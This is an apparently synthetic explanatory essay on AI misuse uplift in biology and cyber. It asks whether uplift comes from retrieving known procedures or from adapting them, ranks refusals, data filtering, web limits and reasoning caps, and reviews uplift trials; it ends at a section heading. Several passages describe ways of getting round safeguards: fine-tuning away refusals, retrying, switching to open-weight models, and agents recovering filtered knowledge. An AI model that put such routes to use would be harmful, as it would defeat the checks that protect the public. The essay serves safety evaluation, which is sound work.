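# Which AI safeguards matter most if misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures

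## What the retrieval view of misuse uplift claims

Misuse uplift is how much an AI system raises a malicious user's chance of success above what it would be without the system. The usual concerns are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Leading AI developers now build safeguards meant to keep this uplift small.

On the retrieval view, misuse uplift comes mainly from the model finding procedures that somebody has already written down and adapting them to the user's situation, while new planning and invention contribute little. If that is right, measures that keep these procedures from users should reduce risk more than measures that make models worse at reasoning in general.

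### Uplift is a comparison

Suppose 100 amateurs attempt a task with internet access and 20 finish. Another 100 attempt it with the internet and an AI model, and 30 finish. The uplift is the difference between the two success rates, 10 percentage points, because 20% could do the task without the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes uplift studies as comparing people who have an AI system with people who have a relevant baseline, such as the internet alone.

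A model's own test score is therefore a poor guide to uplift. The same assessment cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That figure is for the AI working alone. A novice who cannot describe the problem or carry out the fix may gain much less than the score suggests, and an expert who would have spotted the fault anyway gains nothing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accordingly asks developers to publish separate scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI.

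The comparison is harder to define than the arithmetic suggests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that uplift "is not well defined" and suggests that the right measure depends on the imagined user. For a lone actor with little skill and money, it might be the ability to finish a protocol with poor materials and no new equipment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends specifying the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the comparison each time, partly because researchers outside AI safety use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, harmful or not.

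The baseline is also shifting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control group with "basic internet access" may unintentionally be getting AI help. Where AI does help, this would shrink the measured uplift even if models contributed as much as before. Here, the baseline means a user with internet access but no AI.

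On the retrieval view, a model can improve on that baseline even though the comparison user can already reach every public page, because the user may never find the right one. A searcher has to know the right terms, tell a sound page from a worthless one, and put scattered pieces in order. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems let novices reach relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone would. How much this helps depends on the task. If a plain search turns up good instructions in ten minutes, a model that finds them in one adds almost nothing, and stopping the model from finding them would protect almost nobody.

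### Surfacing and adapting

Suppose someone wants to bake a wholemeal loaf in a small fan oven. Surfacing means finding one of the thousands of existing bread recipes and giving it to the baker in usable form, with the quantities, times and temperatures in order. The recipe assumes white flour and a conventional oven, so the baker needs to add water, because wholemeal flour absorbs more, and lower the temperature, because a fan oven cooks faster. Working out those changes is adapting, which means fitting a known procedure to the user's materials, skills and failures. If the first loaf comes out dense and the baker describes it, suggesting a longer rise is also adapting.

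The boundary between retrieval and reasoning is blurry. Much of adapting a recipe to a baker's kitchen consists of surfacing more published material, such as conversion tables for fan ovens or pages on why loaves come out dense, and adding a small inference. The less anyone has written about conditions like the baker's, the more the advice has to rest on reasoning. A method for baking with a grain that nobody has ever milled would be invention, which plays a minor part in misuse according to the retrieval view.

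Both halves appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes how AI systems reduce the expertise needed for malicious activities by combining and interpreting complex information already on the internet and by tailoring advice to a particular activity. It adds that models can supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally gain through hands-on laboratory work. Tacit knowledge is hard to place in the retrieval view because the model may be collecting what practitioners wrote in scattered forum posts and thesis appendices, or it may be inferring what nobody wrote down from general understanding. Removing documents would help in the first case but much less in the second.

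The practical importance of the retrieval view also depends on who the user is. According to the same assessment, experts disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled malicious actors more efficient or mainly enables people with little prior knowledge. Surfacing should matter most to novices, since specialists already have the procedure or know where to find it. If most of the danger comes from specialists, any uplift they get must come from adapting or something beyond it, and the retrieval view matters much less in practice.

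### Kambhampati's "universal approximate retrieval"

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is a well-known source of the idea that language models work by retrieval. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what these models do well as "universal approximate retrieval". A language model produces text one word at a time, each a probable continuation of the words before it, whereas a database returns stored records exactly. Kambhampati called the retrieval approximate because the model only loosely reconstructs the text it was trained on. It cannot guarantee to reproduce even an answer it has seen, and it mixes pieces from different sources. He attributed both the apparent creativity of language models and their fabrications to this mixing.

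His subject was automated planning, not misuse, and his evidence came from planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, a standard one, the solver must find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and a program can check whether the moves work. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reported that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 such problems without a worked example. When they renamed the actions and objects but kept the logic the same, it solved one of 600. Conventional planning software does equally well on both versions because it searches through possible moves, and the names don't affect the search. A model that was really searching should also have done equally well on both. Across a wider set of puzzles, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal.

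Kambhampati split planning into two parts. One is knowing what actions exist, what each requires and brings about, and what the standard recipes are. The other is assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. He thought the models were good at the first and bad at the second, and he suspected that many reports of planning ability had confused the two. This division resembles the one between surfacing and adapting, though assembling a plan from separate actions is usually harder than adjusting a recipe that already works. He also allowed that a model can skip the assembly when it has seen a case that nearly matches the one at hand. That exception is the important part for misuse, because a user who wants a known procedure is asking for such a case.

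He also argued that when a person keeps prompting a model until the plan is correct, the person may be the one guiding it to the answer, and that this method fails if the person cannot recognise a correct answer. A malicious novice often can't. A model's approximate reconstruction of a procedure may contain an error that such a user has no way to catch, so stored knowledge could yield less uplift than its fluency suggests. Access to the original text would reduce this problem.

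These results are now out of date. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. No earlier model had reached 5% on the disguised problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) has since tested models on much harder tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, against 234 for the best conventional planner, and still solved 231 when random strings replaced every name.

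### Why the view survives better models

Refuting Kambhampati's claim that models can only retrieve did not refute the retrieval view of uplift. His claim concerned what goes on inside a model, while the retrieval view concerns how much a model contributes to a malicious user's success beyond what that user could have done with a search engine. A model may reason well and still help most misusers by finding what is already written, just as a trained physicist at a library's enquiry desk can derive results that appear in none of the books but helps most visitors by finding the right book and telling them which chapter to skip.

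If models could only retrieve, any uplift they gave would have to come from retrieval, and the retrieval view would be true almost by definition. The view could also be true of models that reason well, but then it is an empirical claim about users and tasks. Trials so far have given mixed results, and the claim could hold for some kinds of misuse but not others.

The retrieval view is harder to defend for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Finding a flaw that nobody has recorded looks like discovery. A defender of the retrieval view could reply that the search techniques are old and the agent only adapted them to new code. But if "adapting" is defined that broadly, it covers nearly all skilled work, and the view no longer gives any reason to restrict procedures rather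 than reasoning. To be worth testing, the view has to limit adapting to cases where a written procedure exists for roughly the same task and the model makes only modest changes to it.

### Two sources and one output

A model can draw a procedure from its stored knowledge or from the web. Most stored knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, to make it helpful and teach it to refuse some requests. Anyone else who can fine-tune the model could add knowledge or remove its refusals.

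Text from the web enters later, through the context, which is all the text available to the model while it works: the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents. Web retrieval means using search and browsing tools to bring outside text into that context. An agent is a model connected to such tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, and it may run dozens of searches for a single request.

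A procedure from any source reaches the user through the model's output. A chat assistant's output is its reply, but an agent's output also includes the commands it sends to other software, so a check of only the final reply would miss part of the output.

How far anyone can control these points depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor and block its use. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall it, and users who run it themselves can switch off any filter that came with it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks at the end of 2025.

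Four safeguards act on this path:

- Refusing procedural content stops instructions at the output: the model, or a filter around it, withholds text that tells someone how to carry out a dangerous task, as opposed to general facts about the subject.
- Removing dangerous knowledge acts on what the model has stored, either through knowledge filtering, which takes documents or passages out of the data before training, or through unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows what it has acquired.
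- Limiting web retrieval restricts what the model can search for, open or bring into its context.
- A reasoning cap limits the model's general problem-solving ability, whatever the subject, and leaves both sources of procedures as they were.

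## How the view ranks four kinds of safeguard

The retrieval view's argument for ranking a reasoning cap below the other three safeguards runs in six steps:

1. Misuse uplift comes mostly from surfacing and adapting known procedures.
2. A model can surface a procedure only if it has stored the procedure or can retrieve it from the web, and the procedure reaches the user only through the model's output.
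3. Knowledge filtering, unlearning and limits on web retrieval close off the sources, and refusals close off the output. Together they can prevent most surfacing, and a user with no procedure has nothing to adapt.
4. Adapting a known procedure takes little general reasoning, so a model under a reasoning cap can still do it.
5. A reasoning cap also leaves stored knowledge and web access as they were, so most misuse uplift remains.
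6. Therefore limits on content and access reduce misuse uplift more than reasoning caps do.

Research on biological weapons gives some support to the claim that uplift comes from known procedures. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), there had been no credible claims of an AI model suggesting a previously unknown route to such weapons, so any help would mainly make steps on existing routes easier. This doesn't establish how much of the help would come from surfacing procedures and how much from adapting them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of earlier research, treats "access to information and planning" through language models as a single threat. The ranking of safeguards depends on separating the two, because a filter that removes a document restricts access to information but may not reduce help with planning.

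The claim that a model must have stored or retrieved a procedure also has exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that dangerous capabilities can emerge when a model combines harmless training data in unexpected ways. A model that can do this may reconstruct a procedure nobody gave it. On the retrieval view, such cases are rare, but they become more likely as models reason better.

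### Adapting may need reasoning

The weakest step is the claim that adapting takes little general reasoning. Some adapting is close to looking things up, as when a baker lowers the temperature for a fan oven. But if the flour, yeast and oven all differ from those in the recipe and the loaf comes out dense, there are several possible causes, and a remedy for one may make another worse. Kambhampati thought language models did badly at the part of planning that involves handling such interactions.

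Computer scientists have studied a formal version of this question, asking whether adapting a plan to a similar problem is easier than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that it is not guaranteed to be easier. The hardest cases remain as hard as before, even if the new goal differs from the old one in a single fact. Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can even make the task harder than starting afresh. They also found that choosing a good plan to reuse from a large library can be a serious bottleneck. This supports the retrieval view, since it means that finding the right procedure can be valuable in itself.

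A proof in Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* shows how a small difference can make a known plan worthless. In everyday terms, suppose a baker's only recipe is "put the ingredients in the bread machine and press start". A second baker has the same kitchen but no bread machine. The recipe is useless to the second baker, who has to work out how to make bread from scratch.

Liberatore also proved a result that favours the retrieval view. An old plan becomes easy to adapt if it comes with the right extra information and the new problem differs in only a few respects. An example would be a recipe with notes on every common flour and oven. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (2013) identifies further conditions under which reuse is provably manageable.

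These results concern the worst cases of formal puzzles, and most real adaptations may be much easier. They show that adapting a known procedure can be hard even when the new task resembles the old one, but not that it always needs strong reasoning. A cap might make a difference where nobody has written about the user's variation, because the model then has to reason.

Another gap in the argument is that some users can find the procedure themselves. A user with no procedure has nothing to adapt, but these users may paste one into the conversation and ask only for help adapting it. Filters and web limits then do little, because the user already has most of the information they would block.

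### A simple model of uplift

A small model shows how much the ranking depends on these two points. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It breaks an attempt into three parts:

Success = s × a × e

Here s is the chance that the user has a correct procedure, a is the chance of adapting it to the user's circumstances, and e is the chance of carrying it out. The three chances multiply because a and e each assume that the earlier steps succeeded. If half of all users have the procedure, half of those adapt it and a tenth of those carry it out, 2.5% succeed.

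More detailed models take the same approach. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) treats each step of a model-written protocol as a trial that either succeeds or fails, and multiplies the steps' chances of success. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) divides the risk from lone attackers into stages, from the number of people with the means and intent to the deaths that might follow. Righetti notes that removing several barriers at once can multiply the danger.

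With AI, the user has three possible sources of a procedure. Let h be the chance that the user's own search finds it, w the chance that the model supplies it from stored knowledge, and r the chance that the model supplies it through web retrieval. The user ends up with nothing only if all three fail. If they fail independently of each other, the chance of that is (1 − h)(1 − w)(1 − r), so:

s = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − w)(1 − r)

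Without AI, only the user's own search remains, so s = h. Uplift is the difference between the chances of success with and without AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same subtraction but applies it to expected damage. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' thresholds for biological risk typically involve a similar comparison, based on how far a model helps people with limited expertise "compared to other available resources".

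### Two cases with the same uplift

In case A, the user's own search finds the procedure 20% of the time (h = 0.2), and each of the model's two sources would supply it half the time (w = r = 0.5). AI makes no difference to adapting the procedure, which succeeds half the time (a = 0.5), or to carrying it out, which succeeds one time in ten (e = 0.1). Without AI, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. With AI, the chance of obtaining the procedure, s, rises to 0.8 and the chance of success to 0.04, so the uplift is 0.03.

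In case B, the user can usually find the procedure (h = 0.8) but rarely manages to adapt it. AI raises the chance of adapting it from 0.1 to 0.4, and the other numbers stay the same. Success rises from 0.008 to 0.038, which is again an uplift of 0.03. A trial that measured only how often users succeeded would find the same uplift in both cases, yet the safeguards have very different effects:

| Safeguard | Change in the model | Uplift left in case A (retrieval) | Uplift left in case B (adaptation) |
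|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Knowledge filtering alone | w = 0 | 0.02 | 0.028 |
| Blocking web retrieval alone | r = 0 | 0.02 | 0.028 |
| Removing both sources | w = r = 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Refusals that block 90% of both sources | w = r = 0.05 | about 0.004 | about 0.025 |
| Reasoning cap | a returns to its value without AI | 0.03 | 0.0015 |

Case A gives the ranking that the retrieval view predicts. A reasoning cap removes none of the uplift, because AI was not helping to adapt the procedure. Filtering alone or blocking the web alone removes only a third of the uplift, because the remaining source still supplies the procedure half the time. Using both removes all of it. Refusals do better than either measure alone because they cover both sources.

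In case B the order reverses. Even with both sources gone, 80% of the uplift remains, because most users had the procedure anyway and the model still helps them adapt it. The cap removes 95% of the uplift. The other 5% comes from the few users who would not have found the procedure without the model.

By the same formula, if both safeguards work perfectly, removing the sources beats a reasoning cap whenever AI multiplies the chance of holding a procedure by more than it multiplies the chance of adapting one. In case A, AI makes users four times as likely to hold the procedure and no more likely to adapt it, so removing the sources ranks higher. In case B, AI makes them only about 1.2 times as likely to hold it but four times as likely to adapt it, so the reasoning cap ranks higher.

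Some users will need help with both finding a procedure and adapting it. If the poor searcher from case A (h = 0.2) faces the adapting problem from case B, where a rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the uplift is again 0.03, but either removing both sources or applying the cap cuts it to 0.006. Success requires both a procedure and a way to adapt it, so removing either kind of help removes most of the benefit. Even if the retrieval view is right that finding procedures matters a great deal to such a user, its ranking of safeguards would still fail.

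To show which case is closer to reality, a study therefore has to measure help with finding procedures separately from help with adapting them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks, but an overall gain like that could come from either kind of help.

### What the model leaves out

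The largest simplification is the assumption that the three sources fail independently. Language models learn largely from web text, so a procedure that is easy to find online is also likely to be in a model's stored knowledge, and the user has a better chance of finding it too. Suppose that in case A the model's two sources overlap completely, so that either both have the procedure or neither does. The uplift without safeguards is then 0.02 instead of 0.03, and filtering alone doesn't reduce it, because everything filtering removes is still on the web.

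A safeguard can also change the chances themselves. If an agent searches harder after filtering and r rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the uplift in case A returns to 0.03. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems could help users restore capabilities that developers had filtered out. Better reasoning might raise r by helping an agent choose better searches or infer what is missing. If so, a reasoning cap could reduce surfacing as well as adapting, and the table's estimate of zero effect for the cap in case A would be too low.

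Refusals may also be more effective than they are in the model, because they can block help with adapting. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests AI models on biology tasks that include troubleshooting laboratory work. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky tasks. If refusals in case B blocked 90% of the help with adapting as well as 90% of the procedures, the remaining uplift would be about 0.003, close to the result with the cap. Blocking that much of the help may be hard in practice, because a question about why one step failed often contains far fewer signs of danger than a request for the whole procedure.

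A fixed blocking rate of 90% is also a crude description of a refusal, because a user can try again. Clymer and colleagues instead model safeguards as a delay. Suppose someone needs ten hours with an unguarded model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting the same answers from a guarded model takes another 30 hours. The user then reaches that chance after 40 hours, and the safeguard works to the extent that people give up before then. They call this a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but it shows that a refusal's value depends on the user's patience.

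Some users can switch to another model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, and finds that even the best-scoring open-weight model refused less than half of the paper's prompts on dangerous biological topics. Suppose that in case A a developer removes both sources from its own model, but another available model would supply the procedure half the time. The user's chance of success is then 0.03, still 0.02 above the chance without AI.

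The formula covers only one attempt. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) also estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage each success does. Across nine kinds of cyberattack, they found that all of these contributed to the added risk and none was the main driver, though they advise against using their exact figures for decisions. If a model that surfaces procedures also leads twice as many people to try, the expected number of successes in case A rises eightfold instead of fourfold.

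Success at one stage can also count for less than the formula suggests. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" on the long path to an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in a laboratory study to go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the formula, a fivefold rise in any one factor makes success five times as likely. The forecasters may have expected other obstacles to offset some of the gain, or they may have included outbreaks whose causes AI would not affect.

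Finally, the formula omits the burden on legitimate users, which every safeguard imposes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the biological knowledge a developer might filter out also helps with vaccine development, and that automated filters on a model's inputs and outputs can block many legitimate scientific questions. Blocking web retrieval would deprive researchers of recent papers. A reasoning cap has the broadest effect, because it makes the model worse at every subject, including those unrelated to weapons. Developers can reduce these burdens by giving verified researchers fuller access, as some institutions already do with human genome data, but they then have to decide who counts as a legitimate user and verify users' identities.

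## What trials and tests show about finding procedures and adapting them

Most trials of misuse uplift test whether models help at all, so the evidence on whether finding procedures or adapting them matters more is mostly indirect.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners do real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.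 The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

People in the internet-only group could use search engines, textbooks, databases, videos and forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other group had the same internet access plus the models, so a model could make a difference only by finding procedures more effectively than people's own searches did, or by helping people adapt what they found. The trial can't separate these two effects, because participants had the models either for everything or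 not at all.

Other trials compare one model with another. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small exercise in which novices planned a hypothetical project with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The plans made with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison helps show whether releasing Beam adds danger when Kimi K3 is already available. It doesn't show how much either model helps novices beyond what they could find on the internet.

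So few people finished the core tasks in the Hong trial that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a companion survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the success rate observed in the internet-only group, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures).

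A later analysis pooled all five tasks in one statistical model to get more from the data. It estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which spans a modest handicap to more than a doubling. Because this analysis was chosen after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the planned one, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

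### Where the models helped in the laboratory

The individual tasks are more informative about finding procedures and adapting them. The cell culture task required participants to keep human cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Cell culture is a standard technique, and participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for it from the models, so help with finding procedures could explain both the higher success rate and the faster progress.

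In the DNA assembly task, by contrast, a general protocol wasn't enough, because participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents for two particular target molecules. The models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but they were about as likely to ask for the wrong things.

The mid-2025 models appear to have been useful for finding procedures but poor at adapting them, which fits the view that uplift comes from retrieval. Adapting contributed little in this trial because the models did it badly, and later models may do it better. A model that could choose the right fragments would have helped participants with a task that most of them failed, even if access to published protocols had been restricted. Hong and colleagues caution against comparing tasks too closely, because participants chose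 what to work on and had to pass some tasks before starting others.

Models also seem to have helped people get further into the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate at all of them except the final step of assembling DNA. Many novices got stuck at the beginning, when they had to research an approach and work out which materials it needed. Help at that point largely consists of finding known procedures, though it led to few more people completing the tasks.

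Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some of what they needed to learn, such as sterile technique and how healthy cells look, is easier to learn from a video than from a description. Removing written procedures from a model would not affect access to those videos.

In the trial's internet-only group, people with higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The link was almost as strong in the group with models, though less certain. If the models had been doing people's reasoning for them, the link should have been weaker. This hints that they weren't, but the trial had too few participants to be confident.

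A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of struggling cells might have got them better advice. More practised users might therefore gain more. Within the trial, however, people who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, describes the opposite result in the institute's own laboratory studies, where novices who interacted more with the model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Neither result shows whether heavier use causes success, since keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully, while struggling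 ones may ask more because they are stuck.

The same co-author notes that the trial covers only one kind of threat, a novice attempting laboratory work. Trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. Even if this trial clearly supported the retrieval view, the result would not extend to specialists, who need less help finding procedures.

### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported much larger gains with models of the same generation. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, so it was about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds.

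UK AISI found a similar effect for writing protocols. Non-experts who used AI models to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with a group that had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the computer-based trial with the one by Hong and colleagues, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

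The skill needed for laboratory work only partly explains this result. In the simple model of uplift, a low chance of carrying out a procedure shrinks the percentage-point gap between the groups but doesn't change the ratio of their success rates. If models had tripled people's chances of having a correct, well-adapted procedure, they should also have tripled the small number of laboratory successes, but the pooled laboratory estimate suggests that they didn't.

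Unlike laboratory work, a computer-based task ends with an answer, which the model can supply in full. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so part of the measured uplift probably came from people copying answers. A test question also describes the problem, which a novice in a laboratory has to do unaided.

Ordinary searching also worked better in the laboratory trial, where more than half of the internet-only group mastered cell culture. On the computer problems, internet-only novices scored only about 5%. If models added little in the laboratory because searching already worked, removing standard techniques from the models would protect very few people.

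### A task that came with the key paper

One set of problems in the computer-based trial comes close to separating finding a procedure from adapting it. For a long virology design task, the researchers gave the human participants the published paper that described the underlying method. This was the only one of the eight sets on which models didn't help. People without models averaged 0.582 and people with them averaged 0.534, scores the researchers considered statistically similar. They suggest that providing the paper changed the task from searching the literature to reading it.

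This favours the retrieval view, since the benefit of having a model disappeared once people had the right document. But the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for human participants, and some models refused to help with the task. The participants also had programming experience and came from a different group than those who answered the shorter questions. A cleaner experiment would give the paper to half of the people in each group. If models helped only those without it, the benefit would probably come from finding the procedure.

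Other results from the same trial suggest that models help more with adapting procedures than with finding them. The largest gap between the groups, 0.778 against 0.167, came on a coding exercise, where a model can write and repair a program as well as find information. The researchers also used an AI model to analyse participants' written responses, without giving it information about which group each came from. In this analysis, major error correction was 37 percentage points more common in responses from people with models, though the interval ran from about 6 to 67 points. The frequency of independent research did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that correcting errors may explain the improvement better than gathering information does.

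When asked what had helped most, however, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose spotting errors. Either the participants or the automated analysis may be wrong about what improved the answers. Correcting errors also isn't always adaptation, because a model can correct a mistaken fact by recalling the right one.

UK AISI has also tested models, without human users, on designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could retrieve suitable sequences from online databases even when the instructions didn't name them, but they struggled to complete the design, for instance because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Kambhampati draws a similar distinction between knowing the parts of a plan and assembling them. The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so newer ones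 may have overcome the difficulty.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In the human trials so far, participants used models without modifying them. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss after trying to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then improved its biology skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever led to good ones. They let it browse the web during this training because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests.

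The resulting model answered written questions very well and passed the expert baseline on long questions about biological threats. It remained below experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained gpt-oss specifically for that task. They had used another model, o3, to insert errors into protocols from the internet for gpt-oss to find.

This is some evidence against the claim that adapting takes little general reasoning. The model had broad biological knowledge, a browser and no remaining refusals, but it still struggled with the kind of work a user needs after a procedure fails. A defender of the retrieval view could reply that it lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability. One of the two debugging tests emphasized hands-on steps and used protocols that experts had worked with themselves and that were not available online, so what the model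 needed to know may never have been written down.

The other debugging test, ProtocolQA, used published protocols, but the researchers blocked browsing models from certain websites where they might find the answers. That makes sense in an exam, but a real user could compare a faulty protocol with the published version, which is the kind of help that matters if uplift comes from retrieval. The test therefore underestimates how much models can help by surfacing published protocols.

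Wallace and colleagues also tested whether more computation would help by having many copies of the model answer the same question independently and taking the most common answer. This didn't improve scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. The result is weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because voting corrects only occasional slips. If most copies make the same mistake, adding more copies makes that mistake more likely to win the vote. The researchers also kept the model at its highest reasoning setting throughout, so the study can't show how much worse it would have done with less reasoning.

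OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but did not do this for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. After the researchers removed refusals from both, the two models scored similarly on biology, so the cut appears to have made little difference. But halving the data is a weak test of whether documents in the training data matter, because a fact that appeared in a hundred documents would still appear in about fifty. The two models may also differ in ways that hide an effect.

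Wallace and colleagues spent considerable effort trying to make a model dangerous. In their list of limitations, they write that many harmful capabilities "come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning", which is close to the retrieval view. They offer this as a reason why training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have produced a more dangerous model, but they did not test it.

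Their cybersecurity results suggest the opposite. Removing refusals and adding the browser produced most of the improvement in biology but did little for hacking challenges, which the original model had never refused. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, mistakes with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. A reasoning cap looks more relevant here than a limit on web access. However, the researchers had blocked the websites that contained published solutions, so the model could find only more general help online.

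### METR's review of the method

The earlier model o3 had already passed expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but the protocol-debugging test, ProtocolQA. METR, which reviewed the method before the release, therefore thought ProtocolQA was especially important to whether OpenAI would classify a model as "High" capability, the level at which it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. These models remained below the expert baselines only in finding faults in protocols, which is closer to adapting a procedure than to retrieving one.

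METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected an early version that had overestimated models' performance and reran all the models. METR had also recommended the training data with deliberately inserted errors.

For this review, OpenAI asked for changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High classification, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the debugging result influenced the decision to release the model.

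The result is also more than a year old. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with biological filters off and found that they exceeded all of SecureBio's expert scores on fixed-question biology tests. Results on longer agent tasks were strong but less conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry.

UK AISI had already reported that every frontier model it tested outperformed experts at troubleshooting. The gpt-oss study seems to contradict this, possibly because it used different questions and a different baseline. OpenAI compared its models with an expert at the 80th percentile, a demanding standard. If models have since become reliable at debugging protocols, adapting procedures may now provide more of the uplift than it did in the 2025 trials, which would weaken the case for focusing safeguards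 on procedures.

### Browsing compared with reasoning effort

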